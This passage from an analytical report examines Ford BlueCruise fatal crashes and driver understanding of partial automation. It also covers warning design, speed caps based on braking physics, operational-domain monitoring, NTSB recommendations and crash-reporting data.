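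Even the San Antonio driver may not have known about the 65 mph cut-off. The NTSB did not interview the driver, and someone can understand BlueCruise well without knowing a number that Ford left out of the manual. Experience was unlikely to reveal the cut-off either, because cruise control can slow for a stopped vehicle at lower speeds. After thousands of miles of ordinary driving, the driver might have come to expect the car to slow for stopped vehicles.

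Because of Ford's omission, drivers could not make an informed choice when they set the cruise control to 75 mph. But Ford did tell drivers to watch the road at all times, the rule that mattered most in San Antonio, and the car sounded a reminder eight seconds before the crash. Correcting the omission would not necessarily have made the driver look up.

### What owners believe

Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2023), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, surveyed 604 people in the United States who regularly used one of three Level 2 systems, all of which require the driver to supervise. General Motors' Super Cruise allows hands-free driving on certain roads, while Tesla's Autopilot and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist require hands on the wheel.

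| Answer | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 42% | 12% |
| Texting is safe with the system on | 60% | 32% | 14% |
| Texting is safe with the system off | 2% | 3% | 2% |

(The NTSB gives the first figure as 52%.)

The answers about texting are perhaps the most worrying, because almost nobody thought it was safe in ordinary driving, yet many of these owners believed that the system had made it safe.

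The differences between brands may come partly from design. Drivers who are allowed to let go of the wheel could conclude that the system needs less supervision than it does. But Super Cruise owners were older than Autopilot owners, and people who choose different cars may differ in their attitude to risk. Mueller and colleagues caution that their data cannot separate the effects of the system from those of its customers. The survey also dates from 2021, and drivers who say they feel comfortable looking away may not actually do it.

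Of the Super Cruise users who were comfortable letting the car drive itself, 95% had in mind free-flowing traffic on highways with entry and exit ramps, and only 5% included bad weather. They understood the limit on road type quite well. But the road in San Antonio also fits their idea of an easy road. Although a quiet, straight highway is easy for a human driver, a radar still has to distinguish a stopped car from an overhead sign.

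Drivers have long had a poor understanding of adaptive cruise control. DeGuzman (2020) cites a 2008 survey by Jenness and colleagues in which 70% of drivers were unaware of the limits of the system in their own vehicle. That figure is too old to describe today's owners, but the UK government's research review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, also found that drivers had a limited understanding of driver assistance systems and overestimated what they could do. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners tended to think their system kept helping them steer during a manoeuvre, even if it was one that switches off.

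Most drivers learn these systems by trial and error or from brochures and manuals, and only a minority are taught by a dealer. Mueller and colleagues did not ask owners whether they had read the manual. Even if most had, that would be only mildly reassuring, because a person can read a manual in the week of purchase and not meet the situation it describes until three years later.

### Names and descriptions

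Many people form an idea of a system before they open the manual, partly from its name. AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018) reports that 40% of Americans expected systems with names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves.

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) tested the effect of names more directly, through a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 US drivers. Each driver answered questions about two system names, chosen at random from five, without being told which company made the system. People were most likely to think each behaviour in the survey was safe when the system was called Autopilot. According to InsideEVs, 48% thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% for ProPILOT Assist and 27% for Super Cruise.

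In fact, Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, while Autopilot required hands on the wheel. A driver guessing from the names would therefore have been too cautious with Super Cruise and too trusting of Autopilot.

Teoh assigned the names at random, so differences between respondents do not explain the result. But many respondents had probably heard of Autopilot in the news, so they may have been reacting to Tesla's reputation as well as to the word. Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Autopilot System Confuses Drivers About Extent of Automation* (2019) quotes IIHS as saying that Tesla's manual clearly calls the steering a "hands-on feature", but that the message had not reached everyone. This is a little unfair to Tesla, since most people in the survey had no reason to read its manual, but it does show that a correct manual cannot change the impressions of people who never see it.

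Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, used invented names so that the system's reputation would not affect the results. They recruited 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system and gave them a Cadillac with Super Cruise, hiding the real name. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that emphasised what the system could do, and half learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and contained the same safety information.

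The differences were in presentation. The AutonoDrive booklet showed a smiling driver with both hands behind their head. In the video, the narrator sounded energetic about the system's abilities but read its limits quickly and in a flat voice. After the training, each participant answered a questionnaire, drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat, and then answered many of the same questions.

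| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| Knew before the drive that the system needs visible lane lines | 76% | 96% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not respond to vehicles at the sides | 44% | 84% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
| Took more than five seconds to retake the wheel when the system stopped steering | 23% | 6% |

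Of the 90 participants, 88 knew that they had to pay attention to the road. Yet before the drive, the AutonoDrive group was more confident than the other group that the car would avoid a collision in each of the questionnaire's eight situations, including some it could not handle. A maker that asked its customers only whether they had to pay attention would have missed this difference and concluded that both descriptions worked.

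Taking both hands off the wheel was allowed, so it is a sign of confidence rather than misuse. The slow responses in the last row are uncertain evidence. A fact sheet from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020), the research charity that funded the study, presents them as a finding, but Singer and Jenness found no statistically significant effect of the description on whether drivers responded within four seconds. The name, pictures and tone all changed together, so the experiment cannot show how much the name alone contributed.

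Salespeople may tell buyers something less accurate than either version. Singer and Jenness cite interviews with Boston-area salespeople for six car brands, many of whom gave inadequate or incorrect information about safety-critical systems. A maker that writes a careful manual also needs to check what its dealers say.

### Why experience can make knowledge worse

Using a car can strengthen drivers' mistaken impressions of what it does. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, the two groups' answers about collisions became more alike after the drive because the DriveAssist group grew more confident. Before the drive, 27% of that group thought the system would definitely or probably slow down for a tight curve if the cruising speed was too high. Afterwards, 62% thought so, although the system was not designed to do it.

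People seem to treat a smooth 31-mile drive as strong evidence about situations that did not arise during it, though it is only weak evidence. A longer study by Beggiato and colleagues, which Singer and Jenness also describe, followed 15 drivers over ten trips with adaptive cruise control. The drivers tended to forget limits they had learned in training if they never encountered them on the road.

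This is a serious problem for any limit that matters only in rare events. A driver might go years without meeting a stopped car in a motorway lane, and the longer that takes, the more likely the driver is to have forgotten the limit.

### Training in limits and in responsibility

If drivers learn the wrong lesson from experience, a maker or fleet operator could train them. The results so far suggest that training improves what drivers know much more easily than how they drive. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2025) tested different kinds of training in two experiments, and every kind made drivers' knowledge more accurate. Training with feedback improved it the most, and training in a vehicle improved it more than videos did. But training had mixed effects on how participants drove in situations the systems were not designed to handle.

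The style of the materials may matter less than hoped. Researchers at Safe-D, a US university research centre, used a closed test track to compare drivers who had read the owner's manual with drivers who had received multimedia training. They found no difference in knowledge, trust or performance. They also note that any training tends to increase trust compared with none, which may not be good for safety if drivers already trust the system too much.

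Singer and Jenness found a similar problem with demonstrations. Drivers who had watched a researcher use the system on the road rated this training more useful than the booklet or video. But only 70% of them knew that the car would steer itself only on a limited-access highway, compared with 97% of the others. The drivers who saw the demonstration also kept their feet away from the pedals for longer, and were the least likely to take back control within four seconds. Watching an expert use the system without trouble may have influenced them more than the explanation of its limits that followed.

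The content of training may matter more than its format. In *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) compared three groups in a driving simulator. One received no training, one learned about the system's specific limits, and one learned about the driver's responsibility while using it. The simulated car also monitored drivers' attention. Training in responsibility improved drivers' behaviour, but training in limits did not. Training had additional benefits in the particular events it had covered.

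A plausible explanation is that the single rule "I must watch the road whatever happens" is easier to follow than a list of limits, because a driver with a list has to remember it, recognise each situation in time and respond correctly. The rule also applies to limits that the maker has not discovered. A list might even lead drivers to assume that the system can handle everything not on it.

Teaching limits may also discourage people from using systems that would make them safer. In earlier work, DeGuzman (2023) compared the two approaches online and found few differences, but the differences it did measure suggested drawbacks to teaching limits. Interviews also suggested that teaching limits could make people with no experience of driver assistance less interested in using it. That might be good in the case of partial automation, which has no clear safety benefit, but it would be bad in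 the case of emergency braking, which roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead.

Despite these findings, users still need to be told the limits. A driver cannot choose a sensible speed, and a fleet manager cannot set a speed rule, without knowing the speed at which the car stops responding to obstacles. But the findings suggest naming only the few limits most likely to cause a death if exceeded, and pairing each with a clear instruction.

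### Messages in the car

A dashboard message can appear when a limit applies, so the driver doesn't have to remember it. According to DeGuzman's 2020 presentation, a takeover request helped drivers take control sooner, but a car may not always be able to give one. Without a request, drivers who could anticipate the failure paid more attention to the road and took over sooner.

A car can issue such a request only if it detects that it has reached a limit. The Mach-E always measures its own speed, so when it passes 65 mph it could warn the driver that cruise control no longer responds to stopped vehicles. But it could not have warned the San Antonio driver about the Honda if its sensors had not recognised it.

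The timing of a warning matters too. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, Super Cruise stopped steering near the end of its mapped area, with a beep and a flashing red light but no advance notice. Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to take hold of the wheel. Fifteen took more than four seconds, and the slowest took 12. At 60 mph, a car covers about 240 feet in 2.7 seconds and more than 1,000 feet in 12.

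These drivers faced no danger and had little reason to hurry, and the researcher sometimes told them to take over, so the times are only a rough guide. But at 75 mph, a car must start braking at least 1.9 seconds before it would hit an obstacle to stop in time. A message that appears only when the obstacle does will come too late for many drivers, which is a reason to give it when the car reaches the speed at which protection ends.

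Drivers can also get used to messages. Mueller and colleagues asked owners about reminders to watch the road or hold the wheel. Most found them helpful, but among those who had been doing something else when a reminder came, the effects on later behaviour varied widely.

| Effect on how often they did the other activity | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less often | 7% | 36% | 34% |
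| More often | 10% | 19% | 10% |

Slightly more Super Cruise users said they did the activity more often than said they did it less. Perhaps some relied on the reminder to tell them when they had looked away for too long. The table describes habits rather than immediate reactions, so a reminder could still have made a driver look up at the time. But a deployer should not assume that frequent reminders will teach people to pay attention.

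### Why warnings come last

Safety engineers usually try first to remove a hazard. If they cannot, they guard against it, and they rely on a warning only for the danger that remains. For example, a fixed cover over the blade of a circular saw protects a tired worker who has not read the label.

Suppose a car cannot detect stopped vehicles at 75 mph. The manufacturer could remove the hazard by fitting sensors and software that can. It could guard against the hazard by capping assisted driving below the speed at which detection fails, or warn drivers with a sentence in the manual or on the dashboard.

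Warnings rank last because they depend on a chain of human steps, and every one of them has to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of drivers read a notice, 80% of those understand it, half of those remember it when it matters, and half of those are watching the road closely enough to act on it. The share of drivers it protects is then:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.12, or 12%

If the maker moves the notice to the dashboard, perhaps 90% of drivers read it and 90% of those remember it when it matters. The share rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 32%. This is a large improvement for very little money, but the notice still fails for about two-thirds of drivers. A speed cap does not depend on any of these steps, and it works even for a drunk driver.

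The NTSB reached a similar conclusion without calculations, writing that expecting drivers to understand the limits of emergency braking while they judge the risk of speeding "is not an effective safety strategy". It also considers instructions and warnings less effective than a design that keeps the driver involved.

Fairness is a further reason. A warning tells the user about the danger, but the three people who died in the Ford crashes were not the users. They had no chance to read the manual for the car that hit them, and could not have protected themselves by following it.

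Warnings are still worth having because they help buyers compare products, cover dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove, and can reach cars already on the road. The ranking is a reason not to substitute a warning for a guard that the maker could have fitted.

### A model notice

A good statement of a limit includes a number, the conditions in which it applies, what the product will do beyond the limit, and what users must do themselves. It appears when it is relevant.

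Take an invented sentence of a kind that will be familiar to anyone who has opened a car manual: "Automatic braking performance may be reduced in some conditions, such as at high speed or at night." It is accurate, but a driver cannot do much with it. Suppose that the car resembles the Mach-E and that its maker has good evidence of braking for stopped vehicles only up to 50 mph. The maker could write this instead:

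> Up to 50 mph, the car is designed to brake by itself for a stopped vehicle ahead, but it can still miss one, especially in the dark. Above 50 mph, you can't rely on the car to brake for a stopped vehicle. Above 62 mph, cruise control will not slow down for a stopped vehicle and will keep driving towards it at the speed you set. You need to watch the road at all speeds and be ready to brake or steer.

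If the driver set the cruise control above 62 mph, the dashboard would show a shorter version: "Cruise control will not slow for stopped vehicles at this speed. Watch the road and be ready to brake."

| Element | Vague sentence | Model notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "High speed" | 50 mph for emergency braking, 62 mph for cruise control |
| Condition | "Some conditions" | A stopped vehicle ahead, with an extra caution about darkness |
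| What the product will do | Performance "may be reduced" | It may not brake, and cruise control will hold its speed |
| What the user must do | Not stated | Watch the road, and brake or steer |
| When the user sees it | When reading the manual | In the manual, and on setting a speed above the limit |

The third row may matter most, because the car did not brake at all in either Ford crash, while "reduced" performance suggests that it will brake late or gently.

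To publish a number, a maker also has to find out what it is. A published figure would have settled whether Ford's cut-off is 62 mph or 65 mph. The notice uses 62 mph because erring low only makes drivers more careful. A maker with no test results for darkness should say so instead of guessing.

A precise number could make drivers overconfident just below it. Someone might read "up to 50 mph" as a promise and stop watching the road at 48 mph. The first line is therefore a warning that the system can miss a vehicle, and the last line applies at every speed, in keeping with DeGuzman and Donmez's finding about responsibility. The dashboard message should also appear when the driver sets the speed, not each time the car drifts past 62 mph, or drivers will soon ignore it.

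Overselling a product can reduce users' trust in it, although makers may worry that blunt wording about its limits would also put customers off. In a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems, which Singer and Jenness describe, 51 people received an accurate, overstated or understated account of adaptive cruise control. The group given the overstated account trusted the system less as they used it, and ended with the lowest trust of the three groups.

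The studies measured beliefs, hand positions, and behaviour in simulators or on short supervised drives, so they don't show that a notice like this one would prevent crashes. The closest evidence about crashes is a German simulator experiment that Singer and Jenness cite. People who had read an introduction designed to promote trust in a Level 3 system looked away more and were more likely to crash in a critical situation. This suggests that descriptions can do harm, but not that a good one on the dashboard of a real car would undo that harm.

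In San Antonio, the message would have appeared when the driver set the speed, perhaps many minutes before the crash. The driver might have chosen 62 mph instead, or dismissed the message and kept looking at the navigation screen.

A maker could find out more by showing the notice in a random half of its cars. Crashes would be a poor measure of whether the notice works, because the relevant kind is too rare. NHTSA found only six among about 2.5 million Ford and Lincoln vehicles. The maker could instead compare how often drivers in each group set the cruise control above the cut-off, and how long they then look away from the road.

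## Keeping a product within its limits and monitoring real use

Even with a dashboard notice, a driver can still set the cruise control to 75 mph. A maker that does not want to rely on the driver can build the limit into the car, then use driving records to check that the limit works.

### Building limits into the car

The easiest limits to enforce are on things the car already measures, such as its position and speed. Ford, for example, uses geofencing to restrict hands-free driving to approved highways. It approves a highway only if it has a detailed map of the road and the lane widths and curves fall within set limits. The restriction applies even if the driver has never read the manual.

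A geofence restricts only the mode it is attached to. BlueCruise's hands-on mode has no restriction on road type, and the NTSB warns that drivers could therefore use it in unsuitable conditions.

A speed cap should follow from what the braking can do. Let D be the distance at which tests show that the car reliably recognises a stopped vehicle. The car can stop in time only if:

0.2v + v²/2a ≤ D

The left side is the braking distance plus the distance the car travels while the brakes build up force. Solving for *v* gives the highest speed at which the car can avoid hitting a stopped vehicle without the driver's help.

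| Distance at which the car recognises a stopped vehicle | Highest speed on a dry road | Highest speed with half the grip |
|---|---|---|
| 100 feet | 50 mph | 36 mph |
| 200 feet | 73 mph | 52 mph |
| 300 feet | 90 mph | 64 mph |

The developer has to measure the recognition distance, D, in the worst conditions the feature will run in. If a car recognises a lit vehicle from 300 feet by day but an unlit one from only 100 feet at night, the developer should cap its speed at 50 mph at night. A car that avoids a stationary dummy at 50 mph has shown a recognition distance of about 98 feet. Hands-free driving at 80 mph, the highest speed Ford allows, would need about 237 feet.

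A 50 mph cap would make the feature useless on most motorways, but the driver could still drive at 70 mph without it. Studies have found no clear safety benefit from partial automation, so the driver would mainly lose comfort.

Keeping emergency braking on is simpler. The Mach-E already switches it back on every time the car starts, and Ford could also make BlueCruise unavailable whenever the braking is off. Drivers who dislike the braking could still disable it, but they would then have to steer and control the speed themselves.

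The car has to adapt to work zones during a journey. The Mach-E's camera reads speed-limit signs, and the car uses the camera's reading when it differs from the map. When the camera reads a reduced limit, the car could cap its speed at that limit and shorten the time a driver may look away. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford in Philadelphia had been travelling at the posted 45 mph, its safety systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

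The maker also has to decide what the car does when a limit is crossed and the driver does not respond. If a BlueCruise driver ignores increasingly urgent alerts to look at the road, the car slows to about 6 mph, or stops if it cannot detect the lane lines. This is better than continuing at 75 mph with nobody watching, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that the next car may not detect. A better fallback would take the car to the shoulder, which requires more capable automation.

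Some designs keep the driver involved from the start. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that let the driver override the steering with little force. These systems follow the lane less precisely, and drivers who can feel this rely on them less. The NTSB also cites research that found drivers did more things unrelated to driving with a newer system, which steered for longer without interruption, than with the same maker's older one. Smoother steering may therefore make drivers less attentive. Shared steering can counter this, but only if the driver's hands are on the wheel.

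### Detecting the edge of the envelope from data

Speed and position have clear limits, but many conditions matter only in combination. A car might work at 75 mph by day and at 40 mph by night, but not at 75 mph by night. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center, describes a way to learn such combinations from records and check new conditions against them while the system runs.

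Each record is a point whose coordinates are the measured conditions, for example a car's speed, the brightness and the amount of rain. Engineers sort the records into acceptable conditions and conditions known to be outside the domain. The software then scores any new point by its closeness to each acceptable record. In its simplest form, the score for one record is:

score = exp(−d² / 2w²)

Here *d* is the distance from the record and *w* is a width that sets how far the record's influence reaches. The score is 1 at the record itself and falls towards zero with distance. The software uses larger widths where records lie close together and smaller ones around isolated records, so that one odd record cannot open up a large region. It combines the scores into an overall *affinity*:

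affinity = 1 − (1 − score₁) × (1 − score₂) × … × (1 − score_N)

Suppose a new condition lies one width from one record, two widths from another and far from all the rest. The two scores are 0.607 and 0.135, so the affinity is 1 − 0.393 × 0.865, or about 0.66. The system treats the condition as inside its domain if the threshold is 0.5, but outside if it is 0.9.

Before use, the software checks the points that engineers have labelled as outside the product's limits. If any of them scores too high, the software narrows the reach of the records that most influence that score until it drops below a set maximum. To choose the threshold, engineers hold back some acceptable records and decide what share of them they are willing to exclude by mistake. If they choose 10%, the monitor should wrongly reject at most about one in ten future acceptable conditions, provided that those conditions resemble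 the recorded ones.

For a car, that would mean the monitor needlessly rejects conditions for about six minutes in every hour of ordinary driving. Needless rejections can be much more frequent in conditions that are acceptable but rare in the records. The researchers found this when they tried the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They already knew the true domain, so they could count the monitor's mistakes. The figures below are rates per 1,000 test conditions, calculated from their results with a 10% budget.

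| Outcome | Vertical avoidance | Horizontal avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain and accepted | 467 | 340 |
| Inside the domain but rejected | 322 | 398 |
| Outside the domain but accepted | fewer than 5 | fewer than 4 |
| Outside the domain and rejected | at least 206 | at least 258 |

The monitor rarely accepted a condition it should have rejected, but it rejected 41% of the acceptable conditions in one test and 54% in the other. Lowering the threshold as far as possible reduced these shares to 37% and 35%. The researchers had spread many test conditions across the whole domain, including large parts that the recorded flights had not covered and where aircraft in service would presumably spend less time. The remedy is to collect more data from the missing conditions, which must be done safely.

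The method did much better than a convex hull, which is the tightest outline without dents around all the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical domain, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points from that region. The method wrongly accepted 4.2%, and only 0.55% when given examples of points to exclude.

However, the monitor can't determine whether a recorded condition was safe. Owners presumably drive Mach-Es at 75 mph at night on many uneventful journeys. If Ford had labelled all those journeys acceptable, the monitor would have placed the San Antonio drive well inside the envelope. Engineers need to label conditions by whether the car can recognise a stopped vehicle in them, and a journey without a stopped vehicle provides no evidence of that. The monitor also relies on sensor data, so it might respond to speed and darkness but not to a Honda that the sensors had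 missed.

Responding to an alarm can be harder than raising it. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues report that railway engineers can already detect when a model's inputs have moved away from its training data. If they respond by retraining the model, they must also revise its operational design domain, which is slow and expensive. In the meantime, the operator needs a cheaper measure, such as a lower speed or a human check.

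### What the NTSB asked for in 2026

The NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the US Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford on 14 April.

| Number | Recipient | Request |
|---|---|---|
| H-26-1 | Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on overall system capabilities |
| H-26-2 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to notify their maker of reportable crashes |
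| H-26-3 | NHTSA | Require new Level 2 cars to record when the system was available, on, refused or faulty, and what alerts it gave |
| H-26-4 | NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and repeats alerts soon enough to keep glances away short |
| H-26-5 | Ford | Make the same improvements to driver monitoring in new vehicles |
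| H-26-6 | Ford | In new vehicles, keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and set suitable speed tolerances |

In both crashes, the car could drive faster than the speed at which it could recognise a stopped vehicle, and H-26-1 comes closest to addressing that mismatch. Under H-26-6, Ford would consider the system's capabilities when deciding how far above the speed limit the car may cruise. But the limit in San Antonio was 70 mph, and a Ford travelling at exactly that speed would still have been going too fast for its cruise control to respond to the Honda. A maximum speed based on what the system can detect would have addressed this problem.

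The department would need evidence to turn "overall system capabilities" into a number. Euro NCAP already tests cars using adaptive cruise control as they approach a stationary vehicle at up to 130 km/h (81 mph), so American officials would not have to invent a test. The guidelines would not bind carmakers, but the NTSB points out that the industry came to accept NHTSA's voluntary guidelines on distracting screens.

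Both requests to Ford concern only new vehicles, so they would not affect the 129,222 Mach-Es in NHTSA's open investigation unless Ford chose to update those cars or a recall required it. Tesla's Autopilot recall shows that a maker can change such safeguards in about two million cars through software, though some of the improvements to Ford's driver monitoring might need a different camera.

The NTSB asked all three recipients to reply within 90 days, but the response to its earlier requests for better data gives little reason for optimism. After the Williston crash, it asked the department and NHTSA to define what automated cars should record, and to make carmakers report crashes and the miles driven with the systems on. In 2026 it judged the response unacceptable, closed those requests and replaced them with the new ones.

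### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

A maker cannot correct a problem it has not heard about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on 8 March 2024, nearly two weeks after it happened, when the driver posted about it on an online owners' forum that Ford staff read. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month afterwards, when NTSB investigators contacted the company.

Both cars could send data to Ford by *telematics*, a wireless link. One programme recorded speed, location and BlueCruise's status every second on approved highways. It captured about ten minutes of the San Antonio journey but stopped five and a half minutes before the crash, and it captured none of the Philadelphia journey. Ford had designed the programme to evaluate BlueCruise, not to find crashes, and the data did not include whether the airbags had gone off.

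The Philadelphia car's emergency-call feature dialled 911 through the driver's phone, but the crash data sent to Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. The feature is off by default, and it made no call in San Antonio. Ford therefore had most of the necessary technology in its cars but had not set it up to inform the people who needed to know.

The records inside the cars also had gaps. One unit in the San Antonio car had saved no data. Ford suggested that a power cut might explain this, but the car's hazard lights were flashing after the crash. Investigators also needed Ford's help, and a special tool from a supplier, to read some of the data. The NTSB said that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on.

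Since July 2024, all new passenger cars in the European Union have had to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. US rules don't require cars to record any data on automation, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan to start work on adding that requirement.

### Why Tesla reported 85% of the crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named manufacturers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was on at the time or within the previous 30 seconds. The NTSB counted the reports from July 2021 to December 2025:

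| Carmaker | Incidents reported |
|---|---|
| Tesla | 2,439 (about 85% of the total) |
| Next highest | 99 |
| Third highest | 60 |
| Eight other makers | 10 to 31 each |
| Nine other makers | Fewer than 10 each |

(Ford's count is 31 in NHTSA's online charts and 35 in its archived files, probably because NHTSA decided that some reports had not been necessary.)

The figures reflect how much each maker knows about crashes as well as how often its cars crash, so they don't by themselves show that Teslas crash far more often. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes through telematics. Ford's files list telematics as the source for only two of 35, and according to the description of one of those, the driver told Ford.

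Suppose two makers' cars drive the same total distance. The first maker's cars have 500 serious crashes, and its telematics detects 90% of them, so the maker reports 450. The second maker's cars have 1,000, but the maker hears about only 5% of them, so it reports 50. The first maker's cars appear nine times as dangerous, although they have half as many serious crashes.

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* gives the same warning and adds that the agency has not adjusted the crash counts for the number of vehicles or the distance they travel. A manufacturer with limited telematics may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it.

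Better detection probably does not explain the whole gap. Without the crashes it found through telematics, Tesla would still have reported about 415, four times as many as the next maker. Tesla drivers may use the system for more miles, or they may crash more often per mile. Nobody can separate these explanations without mileage data, so the counts cannot show how safe Tesla's system or its rivals' systems are.

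The order also gives companies an incentive to collect less data. A company must report a crash within a set time of learning about it, but the order does not require the company to equip its cars to detect crashes. A company that collects less data therefore files fewer reports and looks safer to the public. The NTSB's proposal for automatic crash notification would remove much of that advantage.

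#### The order's current terms

NHTSA last amended the order in 2025, effective 16 June. A maker now has five days to report a Level 2 crash on a public road if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. A crash in which the car only needed towing no longer has to be reported, although the NTSB's report still lists it. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticised that change and argued that the government should strengthen the programme to get the data it needs.

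In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA sought approval to continue the order for three years and said it planned to make the order a permanent regulation. It rejected a proposal to stop collecting Level 2 reports, because they had informed numerous investigations. It also declined to require reports of near misses or total mileage. NHTSA intends the order to give early warning of possible defects, not to compare companies, so it prefers to request mileage during investigations.

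That is a reasonable use of an early warning, but the public can easily misread the counts. The reporting form includes a question about whether the car was within its operational design domain, but a maker can ask NHTSA to keep the answer confidential, along with the crash description and software version. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a car had left its operating limits.

### A monitoring plan for a deployer

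A deployer needs more than the order requires, because it has to find problems before anyone is badly hurt. The plan below is for a company that runs a fleet of partly automated cars. The trigger levels are invented, and the company should set its own before launch, when it is under less pressure to explain away bad results.

| What to measure | Example of a trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|
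| Share of assisted miles outside the operating envelope | More than 2% in a month | Lower the speed cap or remove roads from the approved list |
| Near misses, such as hard braking by the driver for a stopped vehicle while cruise control is on | More than one in 20 encounters with stopped vehicles | Restrict the feature in those conditions and test it on a track |
| Refused activations | More than 10% of attempts on one road | Check the map and tell drivers why the feature is unavailable |
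| Drivers switching off emergency braking | More than 5% of journeys | Look for false activations and ask drivers for their reasons |
| Serious crashes with the system on | Any | Suspend use in similar conditions until investigators find the cause |

The first row measures q in the risk formula. The company needs to record speed, road type, light and whether the feature is on, then compare them with the written limits. It should count a mile as outside the limits if any one limit is broken or if the combination of conditions is untested.

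Near misses are useful because they are much more common than crashes, and each one suggests that the car would not have stopped on its own. Refused activations are useful too, because a driver who repeatedly tries to start hands-free mode on an ordinary road probably misunderstands where it works, and may be using the hands-on mode there instead.

A rental company has particular reason to check these records because the NTSB considers misunderstandings about a system especially dangerous among drivers who do not know the car. The company may not have access to the data, so it should ask the maker for monthly totals as a condition of buying the vehicles.

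#### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the fleet has recorded no failures. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If the chance of failure in each use is p, and the uses are independent, the chance of no failures in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

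p ≈ 3/n

After 300 uses without a failure, the company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 uses without a failure. A single failure in n uses raises the upper bound on the rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The company also has to count how often its cars face the relevant hazard, not just how far they drive. Suppose its cars drive a million miles and meet a stopped vehicle in their lane once every 20,000 miles (an invented figure), for a total of 50 encounters. Even if the cars braked correctly every time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 6% per encounter. If only five of those encounters were at night above 65 mph, the company would know almost nothing about the situation in San Antonio.

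A clean record is evidence of safety only if the company would have noticed a failure. If its system detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. In the first week of March 2024, Ford would not have known about either of the two fatal crashes from its own information.

#### Reporting and withdrawal

When a measure crosses its trigger level, the fleet operator should send the record to the car's maker, which can check whether other fleets have the same problem. The record should include the number of miles, encounters and failures so that the maker can calculate a failure rate. The maker should then file any report the regulator requires and warn other deployers without waiting for the regulator to act.

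The company should also decide in advance who can withdraw the feature, and make sure that person does not depend on its sales. Withdrawal can be partial. If near misses cluster on unlit roads above 60 mph, the company can block the feature in those conditions and keep it in others. If it cannot identify the conditions that cause the failures, it should switch the feature off entirely until it can.

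A hospital could use the same plan for its stroke software by counting how often staff act on the absence of a flag before a doctor has read the scan. The aim is to measure how people use the product as well as how accurately it works.

### Objections to enforcement and monitoring

Detailed driving records can reveal where someone lives, works or goes for medical treatment, and a camera pointed at the driver is even more intrusive. Ford asks for consent to share data when an owner first activates BlueCruise, but the owner can later opt out and keep using the system. This respects the owner's choice, but the remaining data may be misleading if people who opt out drive differently.

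Much of the plan can be carried out without recording every journey. The car could calculate its own monthly totals and send only those, such as 900 assisted miles, 20 of them outside its designed limits. A crash notice needs little more than the time, the place, whether the airbags went off and whether the automation was on. Detailed records could stay in the car unless a crash or near miss gave a reason to examine them. Employers should be especially careful about collecting this data, because a worker who drives a company car may not feel free to refuse.

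Cost is a weaker objection for a large carmaker. NHTSA estimates that each Level 2 crash report takes about two hours, which adds up to 172 hours a year for an average manufacturer, or roughly a month of one person's work. The equipment costs more, but the NTSB notes that 16 carmakers already offered automatic crash notification on at least some 2024 models, free for a period that was usually five years. A small fleet could not afford to build such a system, which is a good reason for the maker to supply the totals.

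Drivers might also respond to strict limits by switching features off. This matters much more for emergency braking than for partial automation, which is a convenience, so the limits should apply mainly to partial automation. Some drivers may steer for themselves because of a speed cap, and they may well pay more attention as a result. But drivers who disable emergency braking because it often brakes unnecessarily lose real protection, so the company should treat frequent false braking as a fault to correct.

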